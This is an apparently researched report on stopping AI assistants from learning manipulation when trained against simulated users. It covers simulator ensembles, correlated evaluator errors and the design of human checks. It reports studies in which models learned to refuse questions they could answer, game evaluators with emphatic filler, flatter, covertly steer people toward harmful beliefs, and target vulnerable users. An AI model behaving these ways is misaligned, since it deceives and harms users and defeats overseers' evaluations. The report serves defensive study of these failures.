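| Abdulhai and colleagues | Deception score of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model | None reported for the trained models | 20 people rated 60 conversations from the general comparison of models | Not tested |
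| Liang and colleagues | True utility of 0.18 with hindsight, compared with −0.71 without | Utility came from product records, not from the customer's rating | Simulated preferences matched the majority in ten scenarios | Fewer regrets and better purchases, with answers generated in advance |
| Wei and colleagues | Forbidden tactics fell by 56.7% and 55.3% | Similar pattern with a different juror | Reviewers checked 30 conversations, none from step 200 | Not tested |

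## Would an ensemble of simulators prevent it?

Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors against a single language model, so training could favour whatever that model failed to detect. A developer can instead use an *ensemble*, a set of simulators that each computes a penalty for the same reply. Some simulated customers may react to a remark that barely affects others. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines the penalties and on whether the simulators make different mistakes.

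### Three ways to combine the penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores of several reward models. Their cautious rules lean towards a low reward, so the equivalent for a penalty leans towards a high one. If *k* simulators report penalties *m̂*₁ to *m̂*ₖ, the rules become

mean = (*m̂*₁ + … + *m̂*ₖ)/*k*

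highest = the largest of *m̂*₁, …, *m̂*ₖ

mean plus a charge for disagreement = mean + *c* · *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the *k* penalties and *c* is a weight the developer chooses. Coste and colleagues use the variance instead, but the standard deviation is in the same units as the penalty.

The misleading remark in the three-style example has an actual manipulation of 0.7. Suppose a simulator that detects the manipulation outputs 0.7, one that misses it outputs 0.2, and *c* and λ are both 1. The remark then scores lower than plain advice only if its combined penalty is above 0.6.

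| Simulators that miss the remark | Mean | Highest | Mean plus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the penalties are averaged, the remark scores as well as plain advice when just one simulator misses it. Taking the highest penalty works as long as any simulator detects the remark. Adding a penalty for disagreement works when one simulator misses the remark, but not when four do. If all five miss it, there is no disagreement to penalize, and none of the three rules works.

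The cautious rules cause more false alarms. Suppose one of the five simulators gives the honest warning about panic attacks too high a penalty, 0.4, while the other four correctly give it 0.1. Under the mean, the warning scores 1.04 and beats plain advice, which scores 0.90. Under the highest of the five penalties, it scores only 0.80, so training removes it. With the penalty for disagreement, it scores 0.92 and narrowly beats plain advice. Doubling that penalty's weight *c* would catch the misleading remark even when four simulators miss it, but would also lower the warning's score to 0.80.

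Using the highest penalty also produces more false alarms as the ensemble grows. If each simulator independently gives one honest reply in ten too high a penalty, the highest of five penalties is too high for 41% of honest replies, and the highest of ten for 65%. A single simulator can also determine nearly every result if its ratings change twice as much as the others', so the developer should put all the penalties on a common scale before combining them.

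### Errors that the simulators share

Write σ² for the variance of each simulator's error and ρ for the correlation between the errors of any two simulators. The error of the mean penalty then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

This comes from adding *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *k*². The second term, (1 − ρ)σ²/*k*, shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the first term, ρσ², stays the same.

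If their errors were independent, averaging five simulators would cut the standard deviation of the error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68σ², which cuts the standard deviation by about 18%. An unlimited number of simulators would cut it by only 23%.

The value of 0.6 is illustrative, since no one appears to have measured ρ for simulators that report changes in belief. The nearest evidence comes from language models used as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

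The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right on about 94% if the judges had erred independently. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the judges more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and the 94% estimate, even with access to the correct answers.

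The formula describes errors that scatter around zero, so it also leaves out any *bias* the simulators share. If every simulator understates a certain kind of flattery by 0.5 on average, their mean does too, however many simulators there are.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the developer can't find such a bias by comparing the simulators with one another. If the flattery manipulates people 0.5 more than the developer believes, and every simulator's error is 0.5 lower, the measured penalties and the disagreement between them are the same as if the developer were right. The developer can tell the two situations apart only with evidence from outside the ensemble.

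Optimisation also reduces the benefit of averaging. Afrin and Shihab consider an assistant that generates *K* replies and picks the one with the best score. If very large errors are rare, the ensemble overrates the chosen reply by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, apart from any constant offset, where *v* is the variance of the ensemble's error. By this formula, the limit is the same for choosing from about 870 replies with the five simulators above as for choosing from 100 with a single simulator. The result doesn't cover a full training run, but training also searches for replies that score well.

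They also compared rules for combining five judges on 120 maths problems, with 32 model-written answers to each. The combined judges picked correct answers slightly more often than the average single judge and overrated their choices less. No rule clearly beat the plain mean, but only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the rules.

### What ensembles did for reward models

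The earliest evidence on language models comes from two 2023 studies of reward models. Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of the original overoptimization experiments, with a large gold model in place of human raters. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

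They then sampled up to 12,500 replies to each prompt and kept the one that the ensemble scored highest. When the ensemble's score was the lowest reward from any member, or included a penalty for disagreement between members, the gold score never declined. When it was the mean reward, the gold score declined if the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two scoring rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which considerably reduced performance. Adding a fourth member noticeably improved the ensemble, but adding a fifth helped little.

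Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model, each with a different random seed and sample of text, then fine-tuned each copy five times to make five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

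Separate pretraining helped more. When the researchers used the largest reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was also least frequent with the separately pretrained ensembles.

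But every kind of ensemble remained open to some exploits. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data, whether preferred or rejected, were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same way.

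The two studies differ mainly in whose preferences they treated as correct. Coste and colleagues used a gold model's preferences, so if the gold model and the smaller reward models all favored lists, that bias wouldn't have counted as an error. The errors they added were random flips of the preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used real people's preferences, which contain regularities, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every reward model can learn and exaggerate. They also looked for particular exploits instead of relying only on a score.

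Simulated users are closer to the second case. They differ from real people in consistent ways, such as being too polite and too interested after a sales pitch, and many models share these errors.

### Exploits that work on every evaluator

In one experiment, an ensemble failed over a long training run. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school maths problems without showing it the answers. An evaluator model was asked whether each solution was correct, and the reward depended on the probability it gave to answering "Yes".

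At first this worked about as well as checking the answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to above 90%. With much more training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add emphatic claims that no other conclusion was logical.

The researchers then used four evaluators from different developers, including the model being trained, and averaged their scores. The reward rose more smoothly, but the same late collapse followed. The model had again learned to produce empty phrases that most of the evaluators rated highly.

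The averaging rule was stricter than a plain average because it averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth assigns it 0.01, the result is equivalent to a probability of about 0.31, compared with 0.75 for a plain average. One firm objection therefore lowered the reward sharply, but the model still learned to raise it. Outside information did prevent the collapse. When the researchers included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for just 1% of problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

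Shared errors can also remove good behaviour. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half a point. When the researchers made the language models that judged the answers strict, these judges rejected many correct capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. The trained models then refused to name most of the former capitals they had known, although they could still name them when the researchers blocked the refusal.

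Four judges from different laboratories had largely the same doubts. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges therefore didn't help, and the two models trained with it refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former capitals. Just twelve of the 750 training questions were enough to cause this because the models turned the judges' doubts into a general rule. An ensemble of simulators that overreacts to warnings about panic attacks could likewise teach an assistant to withhold health warnings in general.

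Yue and Vance found that when a grader wrongly accepted a particular answer, the trained model repeated it for that question but hardly did worse on new ones. But the habit spread to new questions in all eight runs when the grader favoured a form of answer, such as long answers. They studied short factual answers, but flattery is also a form that fits almost any conversation, so if simulated users failed to register it, the assistant's habit of flattering would probably spread too.

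### Do different simulators have the same weaknesses?

Persuasion experiments give some indication of how similarly models react. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small persuader models with one simulated listener and then tested them with two others. The table gives the rise in the listener's agreement with a claim, in percentage points, averaged over three collections of topics.

| Persuader | Training listener (Qwen2.5) | New listener (Llama 3.1) | New listener (Phi-4) |
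|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Based on Llama, trained | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Based on Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Based on Qwen, trained | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |

The Llama-based persuader improved by 9 to 10 points with every listener. The Qwen-based one also improved with Llama 3.1, but became less persuasive with Phi-4. Liu and colleagues found similar variation with newer models. Their persuader trained only with Qwen3-14B, which fully accepted its proposals in 52% of conversations. The rate was 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case, it was higher than the rate for any untrained persuader in the comparison.

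So the models react alike in many cases, which isn't necessarily a weakness. The persuader trained by Liu and colleagues usually asked what worried the listener and then offered a concrete plan, which could reasonably convince anyone. The results show which messages move simulated listeners, so they don't directly reveal blind spots. Models that respond to the same arguments may well ignore the same kinds of pressure, but that is an inference. The drop with Phi-4 is mildly encouraging because it shows that a habit learned with one model can fail with another, and an ensemble can use such differences.

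Mehri and colleagues tested whether combining simulators makes them more like real users. For each pair of simulators, they picked one at random to play the user in each conversation, then measured the divergence between the resulting mix of behaviour and that of real users. A divergence of 0 means the two mixes are identical.

| Simulators | Divergence, coding | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
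| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Both | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Two groups of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |

Pairing the two best simulators reduced the divergence from real users by 8% on coding and under 2% on writing. A poorly chosen partner can increase the divergence. On coding, Gemma 4 31B had a divergence of 0.297 alone and 0.346 when paired with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly.

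Applying the mean rule in training takes less compute if the developer picks one simulator at random for each conversation, since the average penalty is the same and only one simulator runs at a time. This method shares the mean's weakness, because a tactic that half the simulators miss goes unpenalized half the time. The study measured how simulators make requests and respond, not how far an assistant can influence them, so even a pair with complementary behaviour may miss the same tactics.

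### What real diversity would take

The simulators in an ensemble need to fail on different manipulation tactics. Different random seeds don't achieve this, and neither does just using models from several companies, because their errors can be about as correlated as those of models from one company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same mistakes. It also suggests looking for independent support outside a group of judges that share a weakness, which requires a judge outside the group that lacks it.

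Using different base models still helps if the developer checks that the simulators behave differently. Training on human data probably helps more. Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators, and the one that differed most from the rest was UserLM-8b, which learned from real users' messages. For a manipulation penalty, at least one simulator in the ensemble should also learn from records of how conversations changed people's beliefs and choices.

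Personas should include people whom a tactic is likely to affect, such as a lonely user or one who is short of money. They can't replace different models, since a model that doesn't respond to appeals to guilt may ignore them in every role. When two models disagree about the same persona, at least one is wrong, but when two personas react differently, both simulations may be accurate. Averaging across personas could then hide harm to the more vulnerable person, so it would make sense to combine the models' penalties for each persona first and then look at the worst-affected personas separately.

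The members should also measure influence in different ways, because one phrase could lower all their penalties if they all answer the same question in the same format. One member could rate its agreement from 0 to 100, another could choose whether to buy, and a third could predict the customer's choice as an outside observer. A reassuring disclaimer might change what a simulated customer says about its beliefs without changing what it buys.

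To find out whether the resulting ensemble is diverse, the developer has to compare the simulators' errors on replies whose effect on real people is known. Noise in the human measurements can make those errors look more correlated than they are. For example, if the measured effect on people is too high by chance, every simulator appears to have understated it. With a true correlation of 0.3 and measurement noise as large as the simulators' errors, the apparent correlation would be 0.65. Afrin and Shihab show that two independent measurements of the same effect can remove this distortion.

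One simulator should stay out of the assistant's training. If every member contributes to the reward, all their penalties may fall only because the assistant has found manipulation they all miss. Holding one out reduces accuracy only slightly. With ρ at 0.6, going from five members to four lowers the benefit of averaging from about 18% to 16%.

The held-out simulator should be trained on different data from the others. Eisenstein and colleagues found less overoptimization when they tested their trained models with an evaluator that had learned from the same preference data as the reward models than with one that had never seen those data. The developer should also use the held-out simulator sparingly, because training fifty versions of an assistant and releasing the one with the lowest held-out penalty also selects for that simulator's errors.

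## What can periodic human checks catch?

The developer needs evidence from people to discover a tactic that every simulator misses, including the one held out for testing. Periodic human checks collect that evidence during training. They can catch effects that are fairly large, common and quick, but they can easily miss manipulation that is rare or slow.

### Running a check

Suppose the meditation company checks its assistant every few hundred training steps. Each check could go like this:

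1. Freeze the current version, so that everyone talks with the same policy.
2. Recruit people and assign them at random to this version or to a comparison, such as the company's pricing page or the assistant as it was before training.
3. Ask what they believe about the annual plan and how much they want it, both before and after. Then offer a real choice, such as spending part of their payment on a subscription.
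4. Have the simulator go through the same scenarios and predict the answers.
5. Compare the predictions with what people did, then continue training, stop it or correct the simulator.

Suppose people who talked with the assistant end up wanting the plan 9 points more than people who read the pricing page, but the simulator predicted a difference of only 2 points. The simulator is probably missing a tactic, so the developer should stop and correct it. If the simulator predicted 9 and the actual difference is only 2, the penalty may be suppressing harmless advice. If both figures are 9, the simulator is accurate, but the developer still has to find out whether good reasons or pressure changed people's minds.

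Questions with checkable answers, such as whether the price is about to rise, help here. The developer can also give people the full facts at the end, explain the tactics the assistant used, and ask again whether they want to buy. If they are now less willing, the assistant probably hadn't given them good reasons. This is a rough substitute for the informed-user baseline, although some people will change their answer just because the researcher seems to expect it.

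Opposite changes can cancel out in the average, so the developer should also compare how widely the changes are spread.

### Why asking people is not enough

Many people wouldn't know they had been manipulated, so asking them, though easier, would miss many cases. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an assistant that secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. About half saw warnings during the conversation that pointed out its tactics. Participants who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale and became 11 points more confident in their answers, yet they rated their trust in the assistant's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7. Their ratings of the advice fell when the researchers revealed the hidden aim.

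The experiment also shows why a check needs a comparison group. The researchers steered people towards topics on which their first rating was low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, so part of the 15.3 points may have nothing to do with the assistant. People who saw warnings went through the same selection and moved only 3.3 points, which makes the 12-point gap between the groups better evidence.

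Users can even give higher satisfaction ratings to the more manipulative assistant. In the investment experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a model instructed to use manipulative tactics strengthened the existing preference of 49% of the people who already leaned its way or were neutral, compared with 42% for a model given the same goal without those instructions. People rated the first model slightly more helpful, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.90. A developer should still look into complaints, but a lack of them is little evidence that an assistant isn't manipulating people.

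### A model for the human study

The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are a good template for a check. They covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model told to manipulate, a model given only the goal, or a set of information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments compared conversation with one-sided reading.

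People stated their view on a 100-point scale, had at least five exchanges with the model or read the cards, and stated their view again. They then had chances to act on it. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to invest a small bonus in the same mix. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus, and in the health experiments, they could spend it on a trial of a food supplement.

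The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who had leaned against the position that the model or cards promoted.

| Subject and outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Public policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
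| Public policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The conversations affected what people said more than what they did with their money. The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. It is therefore useful to include a model that is told to manipulate, because if even that model has no detectable effect on a measure, the developer can't take a good result on that measure as evidence of safety.

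The results also depend on what the model is compared with. The health cards presented favourable and critical reviews from a supposed focus group. They changed more minds than the cards on other subjects, which may be one reason the model looked weaker on health. A developer who rewrites the pricing page between checks could likewise make the assistant seem to improve, so the comparison should stay the same.

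A check should cover the subjects and countries where people will use the assistant. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these pooled all three groups, so they don't establish that the model influenced people in India more or less than elsewhere. People there may simply have answered differently, and the materials varied by country.

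Akbulut and colleagues also ran the policy conversations with simulated users. Manipulative cues were more than twice as common with simulated users as with people, appearing in 64.5% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 22.3% of replies from the model given only the goal. The researchers think this is probably because simulated users converse differently. A check should therefore compare what the assistant says to simulated users and to people, as well as how each group reacts.

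People should read some of these conversations themselves. The language model that counted the cues was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

### How many people does a check need?

The answer depends on how much people's changes in belief vary. In the PUPPET study by Shen and colleagues, the standard deviation was about 22 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the 5% significance level, a check with two equal groups needs about

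*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (22/Δ)²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the test's power. Smith and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 25 among people who saw no warnings, so the table includes that figure too.

| Difference to detect | People per group, standard deviation 22 | People per group, standard deviation 25 |
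|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 | 98 |
| 5 points | 304 | 392 |
| 3 points | 844 | 1,090 |
| 1 point | 7,600 | 9,800 |

Small checks are unreliable. A check with 50 people per group would miss a real 5-point difference about four times in five. Even with 300 per group, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval extending 3.5 points either way. The developer should decide in advance how much extra influence is tolerable, and continue only if the whole interval lies below that limit.

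Detecting a change in people's choices usually takes more participants than detecting a change in their beliefs. Detecting a rise in purchases from 12% to 15% takes about 2,000 people per group. Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,200 per group in their policy experiments, so they could easily have missed a real effect on donations.

Rare targeting is harder still. In one of the experiments on training with simulated feedback, an assistant learned to treat only a vulnerable 2% of users badly. If 2% of real users are vulnerable, a check needs 149 randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of including even one of them:

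1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

One person's answers can't establish an effect, because people's views also change for other reasons. Suppose the assistant shifts the views of vulnerable users, who are 2% of all users, by 20 points and doesn't affect anyone else. The overall average then rises by 0.4 points, and detecting that would take about 47,000 people per group. If the developer recruits only vulnerable people, about 20 per group are enough.

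Oversampling, or recruiting more people from a small group, is therefore the only practical way to detect such targeting. Finding 40 vulnerable people would still mean screening about 2,000. The developer also has to guess who is vulnerable, and the assistant may have found a group that nobody considered. Recruiting from several likely groups, such as people who are lonely, grieving or in debt, would help, as would reading the conversations of the people who changed most.

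### When to check

An assistant can change a lot between human checks that are far apart. In the experiments on judge-fooling patterns, blocking one pattern delayed the next by only 10 or 20 training steps. Recruiting several hundred people for a check could take days. The developer should schedule checks by how much the assistant's behaviour has changed rather than by the calendar, and save each version that passes so that training can return to it.

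Frequent checks can miss slow drift. Suppose manipulation rises by 3 points between checks, and each check compares the new version only with the previous one, using 300 people per group. Each check has about a 39% chance of detecting the rise. The chance that four in a row miss it is 14%, and by then manipulation has risen 12 points. A comparison with the original assistant would almost certainly detect that 12-point difference.

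Testing the new, previous and original versions in the same study works best. If the developer instead compares this month's gap between the assistant and the pricing page with last month's, detecting the same change takes twice as many people per group, because both gaps contain sampling error.

Frequent checks create a different problem if the developer uses them to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions are equally manipulative and 300 people test each one. The version with the best result will look about 2 points better than it is, by luck. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen version again with new people.

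Recruiting new people won't help if the questions miss some kinds of manipulation. For example, if every check measures beliefs straight after the conversation, a developer who keeps adjusting training until the assistant passes will favour pressure that takes effect a week later. The check then becomes a training target, as the simulator was. Changing the topics and questions makes the check harder to game, as does reserving one set of questions for the final release decision.

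### Correcting the simulator

A failed check also provides data for repairing the simulator: records of what the assistant said, how people's beliefs changed and what they chose. The developer can fine-tune the simulator to predict these records more accurately, but should hold some back for testing, because a simulator may fit the conversations it was trained on and still be wrong about others.

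One check may not provide enough data to fine-tune the simulator. Wang and colleagues, who ran the document-editing experiment described earlier, fine-tuned their "aligned" simulators on 1,860 conversations for maths and 16,028 for editing. A check with 300 people per group produces only 300 conversations with the new version. The developer could pool data from several checks, or start with a simple correction, such as raising the penalty for flattery if the simulator consistently underestimates its effect.

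The paper describes these as real human conversations, but a larger language model played the user. The same model also played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers. The assistant's accuracy in maths was 82.3% before training, 89.3% after training with an ordinary role-playing simulator and 91.5% after training with the aligned one. Some advantage from the aligned simulator was to be expected, since it had learned to imitate the model that later played the test user.

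The researchers used no human participants and didn't measure beliefs or manipulation. Their experiment suggests that a small simulator can usefully learn from a chosen reference user, but it isn't evidence that records of persuaded people would work as well. Suh and colleagues used real users' messages and tested their assistants on people, but they measured which replies people preferred.

Correcting a simulator once may not be enough, because data from an early version of the assistant may be a poor guide to a later one. For example, Wang and colleagues derived a bound on the effect of simulator errors, in which they define the error as an average over the conversations that one particular policy has with real users. When training changes the policy, the conversations change too, and an error that was small on average can become large.

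If the assistant uses a new kind of guilt trip in 1% of conversations when the developer runs the check, about three of 300 people will encounter it. If training later makes this tactic common, the corrected simulator will have learned about it from only those three conversations.

Suh and colleagues tested for a related problem with their second fine-tuned simulator, which learned from users of later models. Their best assistant's gains carried over to it, which is encouraging for ordinary helpfulness. But neither simulator had learned from users of an assistant trained to exploit a simulator.

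The developer therefore needs fresh data after each substantial change in the assistant. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies a similar loop for reward models, with repeated rounds of labelling, refitting and training. The labels came from a larger reward model, not people, so we can't infer from this study how well human data would capture new forms of manipulation as they emerge.

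### Effects that take months

People may become dependent on an assistant over months, and a half-hour study can't detect that. The final ratings in PUPPET, for example, came straight after the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship and mental health to future work, although dependence seems especially likely in these areas.

Following people for longer helps, but some will drop out. If 40% leave before the final questions, a check that needs 304 people per group must start with about 507. The result may still be biased if the people who leave differ from those who stay, for instance because the most dependent users keep talking to the assistant. Each result would also take months, which would delay training.

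A gradual release is a more practical way to detect slow effects. The company could give the new assistant to a random sample of customers who agree to take part, keep similar customers on the old version, and compare refunds, forgotten subscriptions and hours of use. But by the time a difference appeared, the new assistant would already have affected some of the customers using it.

### The ethics of testing on people

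Human checks expose participants to the manipulation that simulated users were meant to protect people from. Researchers have reduced this risk with several precautions. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, and participants had to pass a quiz on the debriefing. Shen and colleagues had approval to hide the assistant's incentives, avoided subjects such as self-harm, and explained the deception afterwards. These precautions also mean that the studies don't test the situations where manipulation could do the most damage.

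Debriefing may not undo all of the influence. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who had seen no warnings still rated the advice more favourably after the debriefing than people who had seen warnings. Both groups also came to trust AI assistants in general less. Some of that loss of trust may be healthy caution, but researchers should tell people beforehand that the study may affect how they feel about AI assistants.

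Oversampling vulnerable people makes the problem harder, because the people most needed for a check are also the easiest to harm. The developer could test other adults first, then start with a few vulnerable volunteers and stop at the first sign of distress. Alternatively, someone else could read the conversations, as Kenton and colleagues suggested for human ratings. A reader may recognise pressure that the user missed, but can't show how much it would have influenced that user.

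The main argument for testing the assistant on people is that releasing it without such a test exposes far more of them. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a check with 300 people would expose about 6 vulnerable users. Release to a million customers would expose 20,000, and nobody would explain to them afterwards what had happened. The people in the check have also agreed to take part and can leave.

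This argument holds only if the result can change what the company does. If the company would release the assistant anyway, the check only exposes more people to it. The same objection applies to a check that is too small. With 50 people per group and a true difference of 5 points, the check has about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference, but participants still bear the risk.
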